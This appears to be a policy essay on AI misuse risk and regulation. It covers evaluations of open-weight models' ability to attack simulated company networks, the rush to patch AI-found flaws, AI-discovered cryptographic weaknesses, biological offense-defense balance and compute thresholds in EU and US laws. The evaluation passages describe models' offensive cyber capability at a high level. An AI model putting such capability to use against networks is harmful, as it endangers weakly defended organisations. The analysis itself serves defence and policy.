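Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, whereas the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. In a separate test of writing attack code for 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average.

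The average of 17 steps understates the danger to a weak network, because an attacker with many targets needs only an occasional success. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it access. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker with access to 22 such networks has a 90% chance of completing at least one attack. Ten attempts are too few to measure the rate well, and the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

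The test was also easier than many real attacks. The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had built in a route that worked. Kimi K3 might have failed against a monitored network.

Kimi K3's lag behind the frontier does little to protect an unmonitored network, because the US models that reached step 28.5 aren't defending it. The danger to that network begins at a fixed level of capability, set by whatever protections are in place. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which examines organisations whose security lags behind, points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result assumes companies will invest in defence. If a company invests nothing, an attacker who makes some investment has the advantage.

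Anyone can now download a more capable model than they could in July. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported in October that Moonshot had reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company published the model's parameters in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, on three new simulated networks with stronger security, K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier in June. Neither model completed the hardest network AISI tried.

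AISI judged that the gap between open and closed models had stayed roughly constant. A constant gap means that open models improve as fast as closed ones, so a network owner who has changed nothing since July now faces a more capable attacker.

### Repairing flaws in a hurry

Defenders are now repairing many more flaws. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 in November 2026, nearly 20 times the number in November 2025, according to figures from the security firm Qualys in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said in the same article that AI helps companies find ten times more vulnerabilities and is more useful to defenders than to attackers. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies urged organisations to use "the defenders' window", according to Insurance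 Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the companies hoped to reach the stage at which more effort favours defence before attackers could use the remaining flaws.

Repairs can also cause outages. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, examined the possible causes of large technology outages that hit several organisations in November 2026. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed an outage at the National Security Agency (NSA) on patching. AI had helped find flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and Clayton said that some systems did not come back up as expected after staff repaired them. The NSA said only that the outage happened during scheduled maintenance.

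A defect in a network fix that Microsoft had begun installing in the summer partly caused its outage, and the company said AI was not the cause. The government and several of the companies saw no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Only Clayton's account of the NSA therefore directly links an outage to the rush to repair flaws that AI had helped find.

Yuval Itzchakov, an executive at a security company, said in The Straits Times that emergency patches are often installed in core systems within hours and without full testing. A hospital remains open to attack while it tests a patch, but installing the patch at once may disable the hospital's own computers.

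Defenders could reduce their work by prioritizing which flaws to fix. The security firm VulnCheck knew of real attacks on only 1,363, or about 1.4%, of the roughly 100,000 flaws publicly disclosed in 2026. But that share may rise if AI makes it worthwhile to exploit flaws that once weren't worth an expert's time.

Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Google has found hackers using AI to do this. This weakens the argument that a newer model can protect against an older one, because the older model may be able to exploit a flaw it couldn't have found without the patch. Anyone who hasn't installed the patch is then worse off than before its release, and Lohn and Jackson estimate that many machines go unpatched for months.

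### Replacing weak cryptography

Some weaknesses cannot be patched, so users have to replace the whole system. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company, in its own tests of unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. Because the mathematics itself is at fault, the weaknesses are as old as the methods.

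The companies told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. NIST's post-quantum standards already provide a replacement, which relies on different mathematics and is meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies had expected to need several more years to switch their own systems, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) had already committed eight technology companies to helping others make the same change.

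This is the clearest example so far of defenders getting an early warning from frontier models. The first people known to have found the weaknesses wanted them fixed, and they could report them before releasing the models. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an earlier and even less dangerous case. Researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, but the attack affected no system in regular use.

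Outsiders can't yet judge how much time the December warning gave defenders. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government have named the affected standards or explained whether the weaknesses undermine them or break them completely. This secrecy denies attackers a useful clue, but it also led to rumours that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The companies haven't made clear whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, another developer could probably find them too.

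The end of June 2027 is about seven months after the announcement, and seven months is also the upper end of AISI's and Barry's estimates of how far open-weight models trail in computer security. The true lag may be longer, because the models that made the discoveries were not public. But a small bank or a water company will probably take longer to switch than these two companies, which are rich and know exactly what is wrong. If the weaknesses allow someone to read encrypted messages, switching also won't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded.

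### Why defence is slower in biology

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, so any application of their theory to biology is tentative. The hardest condition to meet is that the defender can eventually protect every point. A vaccine may protect well against one virus, but complete coverage would require protection against every pathogen someone might make, including ones that don't exist yet. A gap also does more harm in biology than in cybersecurity, because a contagious pathogen released in one poorly protected city can spread to others, while a hacker who breaks into one company doesn't automatically get into the next.

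Measures that work against many pathogens come closest to meeting the condition. Masks and clean indoor air can protect people from an airborne virus that nobody has seen before, whichever AI model helped make it. Toner also suggests investing in a universal flu vaccine and antiviral drugs that work against a broad range of viruses.

Better AI speeds up only part of the work of developing and delivering a vaccine against a particular virus. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. US regulators authorised the vaccine that December, and most of the world's population received their first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine after that. A model that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved a few days out of eleven months. Saving more time would have required faster trials, manufacturing and delivery.

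The leaders' advantage may also disappear if recovering a known virus has a performance ceiling. Pilz and colleagues note that safety then depends on whether the capability favours attack or defence. The leading developer and the novice would have equally good instructions, but only the defender would also need a factory and regulatory approval.

There is little evidence on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study, which suggests that biosecurity currently favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to ask which side is ahead, since the goal is to strengthen defence in either case. That is sensible advice for people who build defences, but a developer deciding whether to publish a model's parameters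 still needs to know which side is ahead, because the release would be irreversible.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Defenders can do much more than build a better AI model. Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into three kinds, by where each interrupts the path from a harmful use of AI to the final damage. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, defence lowers the chance that it causes an initial harm, and remedy limits the damage that follows. Bernardi and colleagues illustrate these with cyberattacks, election manipulation and loss of control, but the same categories apply equally well to biology.

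| Kind of adaptation | Biological attack | Cyberattack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | DNA suppliers screen orders and customers | Countries cooperate to track and prosecute attackers |
| Defence | Masks and clean air keep a released pathogen from infecting people | Defenders find and repair flaws with AI |
| Remedy | Doctors treat the infected, and health agencies contain the outbreak | Hospitals switch to backup power |

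Avoidance, defence and remedy roughly match the three factors in Anterola and colleagues' formula: the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the harm done by a success. If each halved its factor, the expected harm would fall to an eighth. To offset a hundredfold growth in attempts, each would have to cut its factor to about 22% of its former size, whereas DNA screening alone would have to stop 99% of attempts. Several mediocre measures can therefore replace a nearly perfect one, as long as the same attacker can't easily get round all of them.

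Society also has to choose these measures and put them in place. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking whether it works. Each stage can take years. They note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. The US research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H responded faster when they funded a competition to secure critical infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding flaws to spread.

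### Whether the buffer is long enough

Toner's adaptation buffer sets the deadline for this work. If the buffer lasts B years and the necessary defences take L years from its start, society is exposed for

L − B years

or not at all if L is smaller than B.

Suppose that B is 12 months and the capability is finding a certain kind of software flaw. If defenders can repair those flaws everywhere in three months, they finish nine months before anyone can download a model with this capability. Attackers who download it will find none of those flaws left to exploit, as the frontier view predicts.

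Now suppose the capability is helping novices make a pathogen, and the vaccines, factories and stockpiles needed to contain it take five years. The same 12 months leave society exposed for four years. If the chance of a catastrophic attack is 5% each year, the total chance over those four years is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. The next table compares ways of lowering that chance, again with invented numbers.

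| Change | Years exposed | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 19% |
| Developers delay open release by six months | 3.5 | 16% |
| Better forecasts let work begin a year earlier | 3 | 14% |
| Both | 2.5 | 12% |
| Quick measures halve the yearly risk, with no change in timing | 4 | 10% |

Toner recommends both ways of lengthening the buffer. In this example, each helps a little, but measures that take effect quickly help more, even though they are only half effective. Some of her suggestions, such as DNA screening and stockpiles of protective equipment, might work this way, while others, such as new vaccines and a larger system for detecting outbreaks, would take longer. She offers the list as a sketch and says she isn't an expert in biosecurity.

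The example also shows that treating a model as harmless once it trails the frontier by a certain time would be safe only if defenders had put the necessary protections in place within that time. Three months might be enough for the software flaw, but protection against the pathogen would take five years. A single cutoff would therefore be too strict for the software flaw or too lax for the pathogen.

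### If AI progress speeds up

Rapid progress could shorten the buffer. Suppose AI development, including the spread of models, doubles in speed, so B falls from 12 months to 6. The software repair still finishes in time, and the exposure to the pathogen grows only from 4 years to 4.5.

The greater problem is that new dangers would arrive more often. If one new capability a year required five years of defensive work, society would be exposed to four dangers at any time. If AI advanced twice as fast, two would arrive each year and each would leave society exposed for 4.5 years, so it would face nine at once. If AI also halved the time needed to build defences, the number would return to four. Defenders would therefore have to speed up as much as AI does to keep the number from rising, and much of their work depends on factories, clinical trials and public budgets.

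Toner concedes that buffers may be too short, and that concern is strongest here. If several new kinds of misuse arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption, geopolitical turmoil and the possible loss of control over AI, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". She proposes starting several large, urgent projects for each threat.

Supporters of stricter controls could reply that the controls are meant to prevent long exposures. In the five-year example, however, delay alone would remove the exposure only if governments kept the capability out of public hands for four more years. Every developer able to match it, in every country, would have to withhold it.

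It may be more practical to start on general-purpose defences before anyone knows the exact threat. Cryptographers designed the post-quantum standards to guard against quantum computers, so a replacement was ready when AI found weaknesses in the older systems. Clean indoor air and broad-spectrum antivirals could serve the same purpose in biology, but only if governments pay for them before knowing which pathogen to expect.

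## Which threshold laws use, and which way it should move

Some defences take years to build, which gives governments a reason to restrict some models in the meantime. Developers need to know in advance which models such a law covers, and most of these laws and bills cover models trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP. In practice, the dispute about thresholds is then about whether that amount should go down, go up or stay the same as algorithms improve.

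### One line, two directions

Suppose that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP this year is just capable enough to be dangerous, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same capability threefold each year. On the absolute view, the line after t years should be

10^26 / 3^t

which is about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP after four years. A legislature that left its line at 10^26 would by then exempt models as dangerous as those it first set out to cover.

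On the frontier view, the legal threshold should change with the size of the largest training runs. Suppose the largest run this year uses 10^27 FLOP, the largest runs grow fourfold a year, and the law covers any run within a factor of ten of the largest. The threshold would then be 10^26 FLOP this year and 4 × 10^26 FLOP next year.

| Year | Line for a fixed capability | Line a factor of ten below the largest run |
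|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^27 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^28 |

Both lines start in the same place, and four years later one is about 20,000 times the other.

Algorithmic progress explains only the first column. If every developer has the same algorithms, a threefold gain improves the largest model and smaller ones alike, so a model with a tenth of the compute stays about as far behind as before. The second column rises because developers spend more and chips improve. Better algorithms are therefore a reason to lower a compute threshold or leave it alone, but not to raise it.

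Even on the absolute view, there can be other reasons to raise the threshold. If DNA screening and vaccine stockpiles meant that an attacker needed a model with ten times the effective compute, the threshold could rise tenfold, which would offset about two years of algorithmic progress. Testing might also show that the original threshold was too low, since nobody has established that danger begins at 10^26 FLOP or any other round number.

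A compute threshold that falls over time soon covers many more models. By the end of 2023, developers had released 4 notable models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, 19 with more than 10^24 and 54 with more than 10^23, according to counts in Kumar and Manning.

### What existing laws assume

The European Union's AI Act combines a relative threshold with a fixed one. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. But it also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a figure that stays the same unless the European Commission changes it.

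The presumption will fit the definition less well as the leading models use more compute. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 27 models will exceed 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2028. A new model trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP would then have used about a hundredth of the compute of those models, or less, yet the law would still presume that it matched the best. The presumption can also miss capable models. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5, although its estimated training compute was below the threshold. The Act allows for both errors, since a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

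The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, and the Act mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. But the stated aim is to keep the threshold current with the state of the art. If the Commission follows the definition, it will raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow, and the law may stop covering models that could help a novice make a pathogen, even though those models would be just as helpful as before.

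A single word can determine whether a definition sets an absolute or a relative threshold. An early British government definition of frontier AI referred to the capabilities of "today's most advanced models", and a later version dropped "today's". Koessler and colleagues note that this change implies the frontier moves as models improve.

American rules have mostly used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above that threshold, and set a second one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold reflected the absolute view, because a specialised model can be dangerous in biology with a thousandth of a frontier chatbot's compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Evo 2, the DNA model that the Arc Institute published that year, took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which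 is twenty times the order's biological threshold but a fiftieth of its general one. AlphaFold used less compute than even the biological threshold.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. It defines catastrophic risk in absolute terms, as a fixed amount of harm: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Legislators narrowed an earlier draft to address opposition, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They excluded foundation models below the compute line, raised the revenue at which a company counts as a "large frontier developer" from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust one of the definitions by regulation. A state agency will recommend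 updates each year, but only the legislature can make them.

If the estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP is right, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, would fall below California's threshold. OpenAI would still have duties under the law for any larger model, but a company whose best model resembled GPT-5 would have none.

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three states. The comparison favours mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument for flexible duties, but a company has to publish a safety plan only if the law covers it, and coverage still depends on a fixed number.

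### A line that can only go up

In July 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the federal *FRONTIER Act* (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training and later modifications (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would therefore exceed the threshold if a company trained it further with another 2 × 10^25.

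The bill would let a new official in the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it. The official would have to review the threshold at least every two years and set it where it best separates models and developers that present catastrophic risk from those that don't. The official would consider factors including advances in algorithmic efficiency.

These instructions conflict. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a fixed amount of harm, much as California does. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls ninefold from one review to the next. An official who found that models at 2 × 10^25 FLOP now presented catastrophic risk would have the evidence the bill requires but no power to act on it.

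A rule that allows only increases makes more sense as protection for small developers. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross any fixed compute threshold, and raising it keeps them exempt. But the bill already protects small companies by basing its heavier requirements on revenue and AI spending. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. Independent verification applies only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending. The official could therefore lower the compute threshold without subjecting every start-up to audits.

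The threshold also limits the bill's emergency power. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but only if it is a frontier model. The Secretary could not suspend a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, however dangerous it proved, and each increase in the threshold would exempt more models.

The FRONTIER Act also contains a marginal test. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The baseline would therefore include textbooks but not rivals' chatbots, so it would not rise with each new release. The Act is worded less carefully elsewhere. It counts a model's help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", so a developer might argue that help already available from a downloadable rival model does not count.

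An earlier federal bill, from 2025, made its threshold hard to raise or lower. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition to replace the threshold of 10^26, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

| Rule | Line in FLOP | Who can move it |
|---|---|---|
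| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission, up or down |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | The Commerce Department, up or down |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The legislature |
| Federal bill of 2025 | 10^26 | Congress, on a proposal from the Energy Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10^26 | The Commerce Department, only up |

### The bills of December 2026

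Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two other bills have joined it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would have government staff test models inside the companies before the companies themselves use them.

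In all three, government decisions depend on tests of the model or on independent verification, so compute mainly determines which models get that scrutiny. A low compute threshold would then mean spending some time testing harmless models, but a high one could let a dangerous model go untested.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announces the SAFE AI Act, contains no compute figure. Jacobs describes the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes", which leaves open whether its coverage would widen or narrow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP when the bill passes would take 1.9 × 10^25 after 18 months. On the absolute view, a threshold copied from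 California's law would therefore be about five times too high when those measures took effect.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would also let the government's testing centre, CAISI, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or the resources used to develop them. A limit on growth would delay the first model to reach a dangerous level, but would do little to stop smaller developers from catching up afterwards.

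### How many models each line would catch

Kumar and Manning's forecast is the most detailed attempt to count the models on each side of these lines. It starts from the total computing power available for AI and works down to individual models in three steps:

1. Total AI compute grows by a median of 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a 3.4-fold estimate based on chip production and use, which counts three times, and the 6.3-fold historical growth in training compute, which counts once.
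2. Training of released models takes 40% of that total in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
3. The training share is divided among models of different sizes as it was from 2017 to 2023. Models within a factor of ten of the largest get roughly 90%, and each lower band gets about a tenth as much as the one above.

The largest model takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. The researchers then fill each band with randomly chosen models until its compute runs out, and repeat the process 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first three columns of counts are running totals, and the last covers only the models released that year.

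| Year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

The median total number of models above the EU's threshold grows by 32 in 2026 and by 48 in 2028. This growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential, since the total rises 1.7-fold in 2026 but only 1.4-fold in 2028.

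The steadiness of the last column follows almost directly from the assumptions. If the largest model takes a share s of the year's training compute, and the compute spent on models up to a given size is proportional to that size, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest is about

ln(10) / s ≈ 2.3 / s

With s at 16%, near the middle of the assumed range on a logarithmic scale, the rule covers about 15 models. This count depends on how concentrated the industry is, not how fast it grows, because total compute doesn't appear in the formula. The rule would cover about 5 models if the largest run took half of all training compute, and 46 if it took only 5%. The historical counts varied more than the forecast medians do, going from 7 in 2020 to 19 in 2021 and 11 in 2023.

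Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023, and every observed count fell inside the 90% intervals. They regard this as considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than it sounds because they fitted the model to data that included those years.

The number of models that regulators would have to supervise also differs from these numbers. A model sold only in China would be outside European law, and Kumar and Manning were unsure whether the EU's rules would cover image and video generators. Companies that modify someone else's model might have duties of their own, which would raise the number. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments either hire more staff and lighten the duties on less risky models, or exclude some models from the rules. The first option is better suited to a danger that arises at a fixed level of capability, because it keeps every dangerous model under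 supervision.

### Compute as a stand-in for capability

All these thresholds rest on the assumption that training compute is a reasonable guide to what a model can do. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a limited version of this assumption. They argue that compute correlates with capability, that a company can estimate it before training starts, and that an outsider can check it. They would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that need a closer look.

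Koessler and colleagues agree, calling training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and capability a better one. In their view, a compute threshold shouldn't determine whether a risk is acceptable. Its advantage is that it can be applied before there is a model to test.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, is more critical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models often outperform larger ones from a year or two earlier, and developers can improve a model without adding much training compute, by using better data or letting it work longer on each answer. Hooker thinks fixed thresholds are likely to fail, and suggests thresholds that adjust to the models being released at the time.

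Her criticism of fixed thresholds is right, but her remedy works only if a model's danger depends on how capable it is relative to other models. If smaller models keep matching older, larger ones, a threshold that tracks each year's releases will rise while dangerous capabilities appear in smaller models.

Later events have strengthened the criticism more than the defence. Models that reason at length get part of their ability from compute used after training. Neither California's law nor the FRONTIER Act counts that compute when a customer uses it. A developer can also distil a small model from a large one while staying far below the threshold. New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute.

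Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, wants rules aimed at "threshold-crossing capabilities", which let malicious people do things that were previously impossible or impractical. He gives bioweapons as a leading example. This is close to a marginal test that compares what people can do with AI to what they could do before it existed. His article in The Regulatory Review, *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, also argues that the Chinese company DeepSeek's inexpensive model showed that more developers can reach the frontier than people had thought.

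Frazier's approach avoids converting capability into FLOP, but regulators would have to recognise the leap when it came. He concedes that reasonable people could disagree about borderline cases. The laboratory and written trials of biological uplift suggest such cases will be common, since they show gradual gains and no obvious leap.

A law could use the two kinds of threshold in sequence. It could require developers to test any model above a low compute line, and then base the expensive duties on the results. The compute line would have to fall as algorithms improved, but setting it too low would add a modest burden, because most of the additional models would need only a test.

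### What each kind of line misses

Four years into the earlier example, a developer uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model somewhat more capable than the one that first counted as dangerous. California's threshold is 50 times that amount of compute, the EU's is 5 times, and the frontier threshold is more than 10,000 times, so only the threshold that has been falling covers the model.

A falling threshold fails if regulators misjudge how fast to lower it. If they assume a threefold annual efficiency gain and the real gain is tenfold, the compute needed for a dangerous model after four years is 10^22 FLOP, about 120 times below their threshold. If the real gain is smaller than they assumed, the threshold will cover a growing number of harmless models. A general threshold also misses specialised biological models unless the law sets a separate one for them, as the 2023 order did.

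A weakness specific to a frontier line is that it can exempt a model just because another company trained a larger one. Suppose the largest run so far is 10^27 FLOP and a rival's model, trained with 5 × 10^26, is covered. If one company then completes a run of 10^28, the line rises to 10^27 and the rival's next model of the same size is exempt, although neither the rival nor anyone's defences have changed. Kumar and Manning's version would fix the reference model for three months at a time, so developers would know which threshold applied, but the line would still jump at the next update.

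Revenue thresholds can exclude a dangerous developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares state laws with an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, which would count a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million. A small, well-financed laboratory that gave its models away could therefore fall outside the draft's definition, whatever the size of its models. The state laws use revenue only to identify large developers, which have additional duties.

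Any of these lines can apply to a model too late. When a falling line reaches 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, many models that developers released years earlier, when the law didn't apply to them, will also exceed it. A regulator could order the developers to test those models and publish the results, but people who had already downloaded the parameters would still have them.
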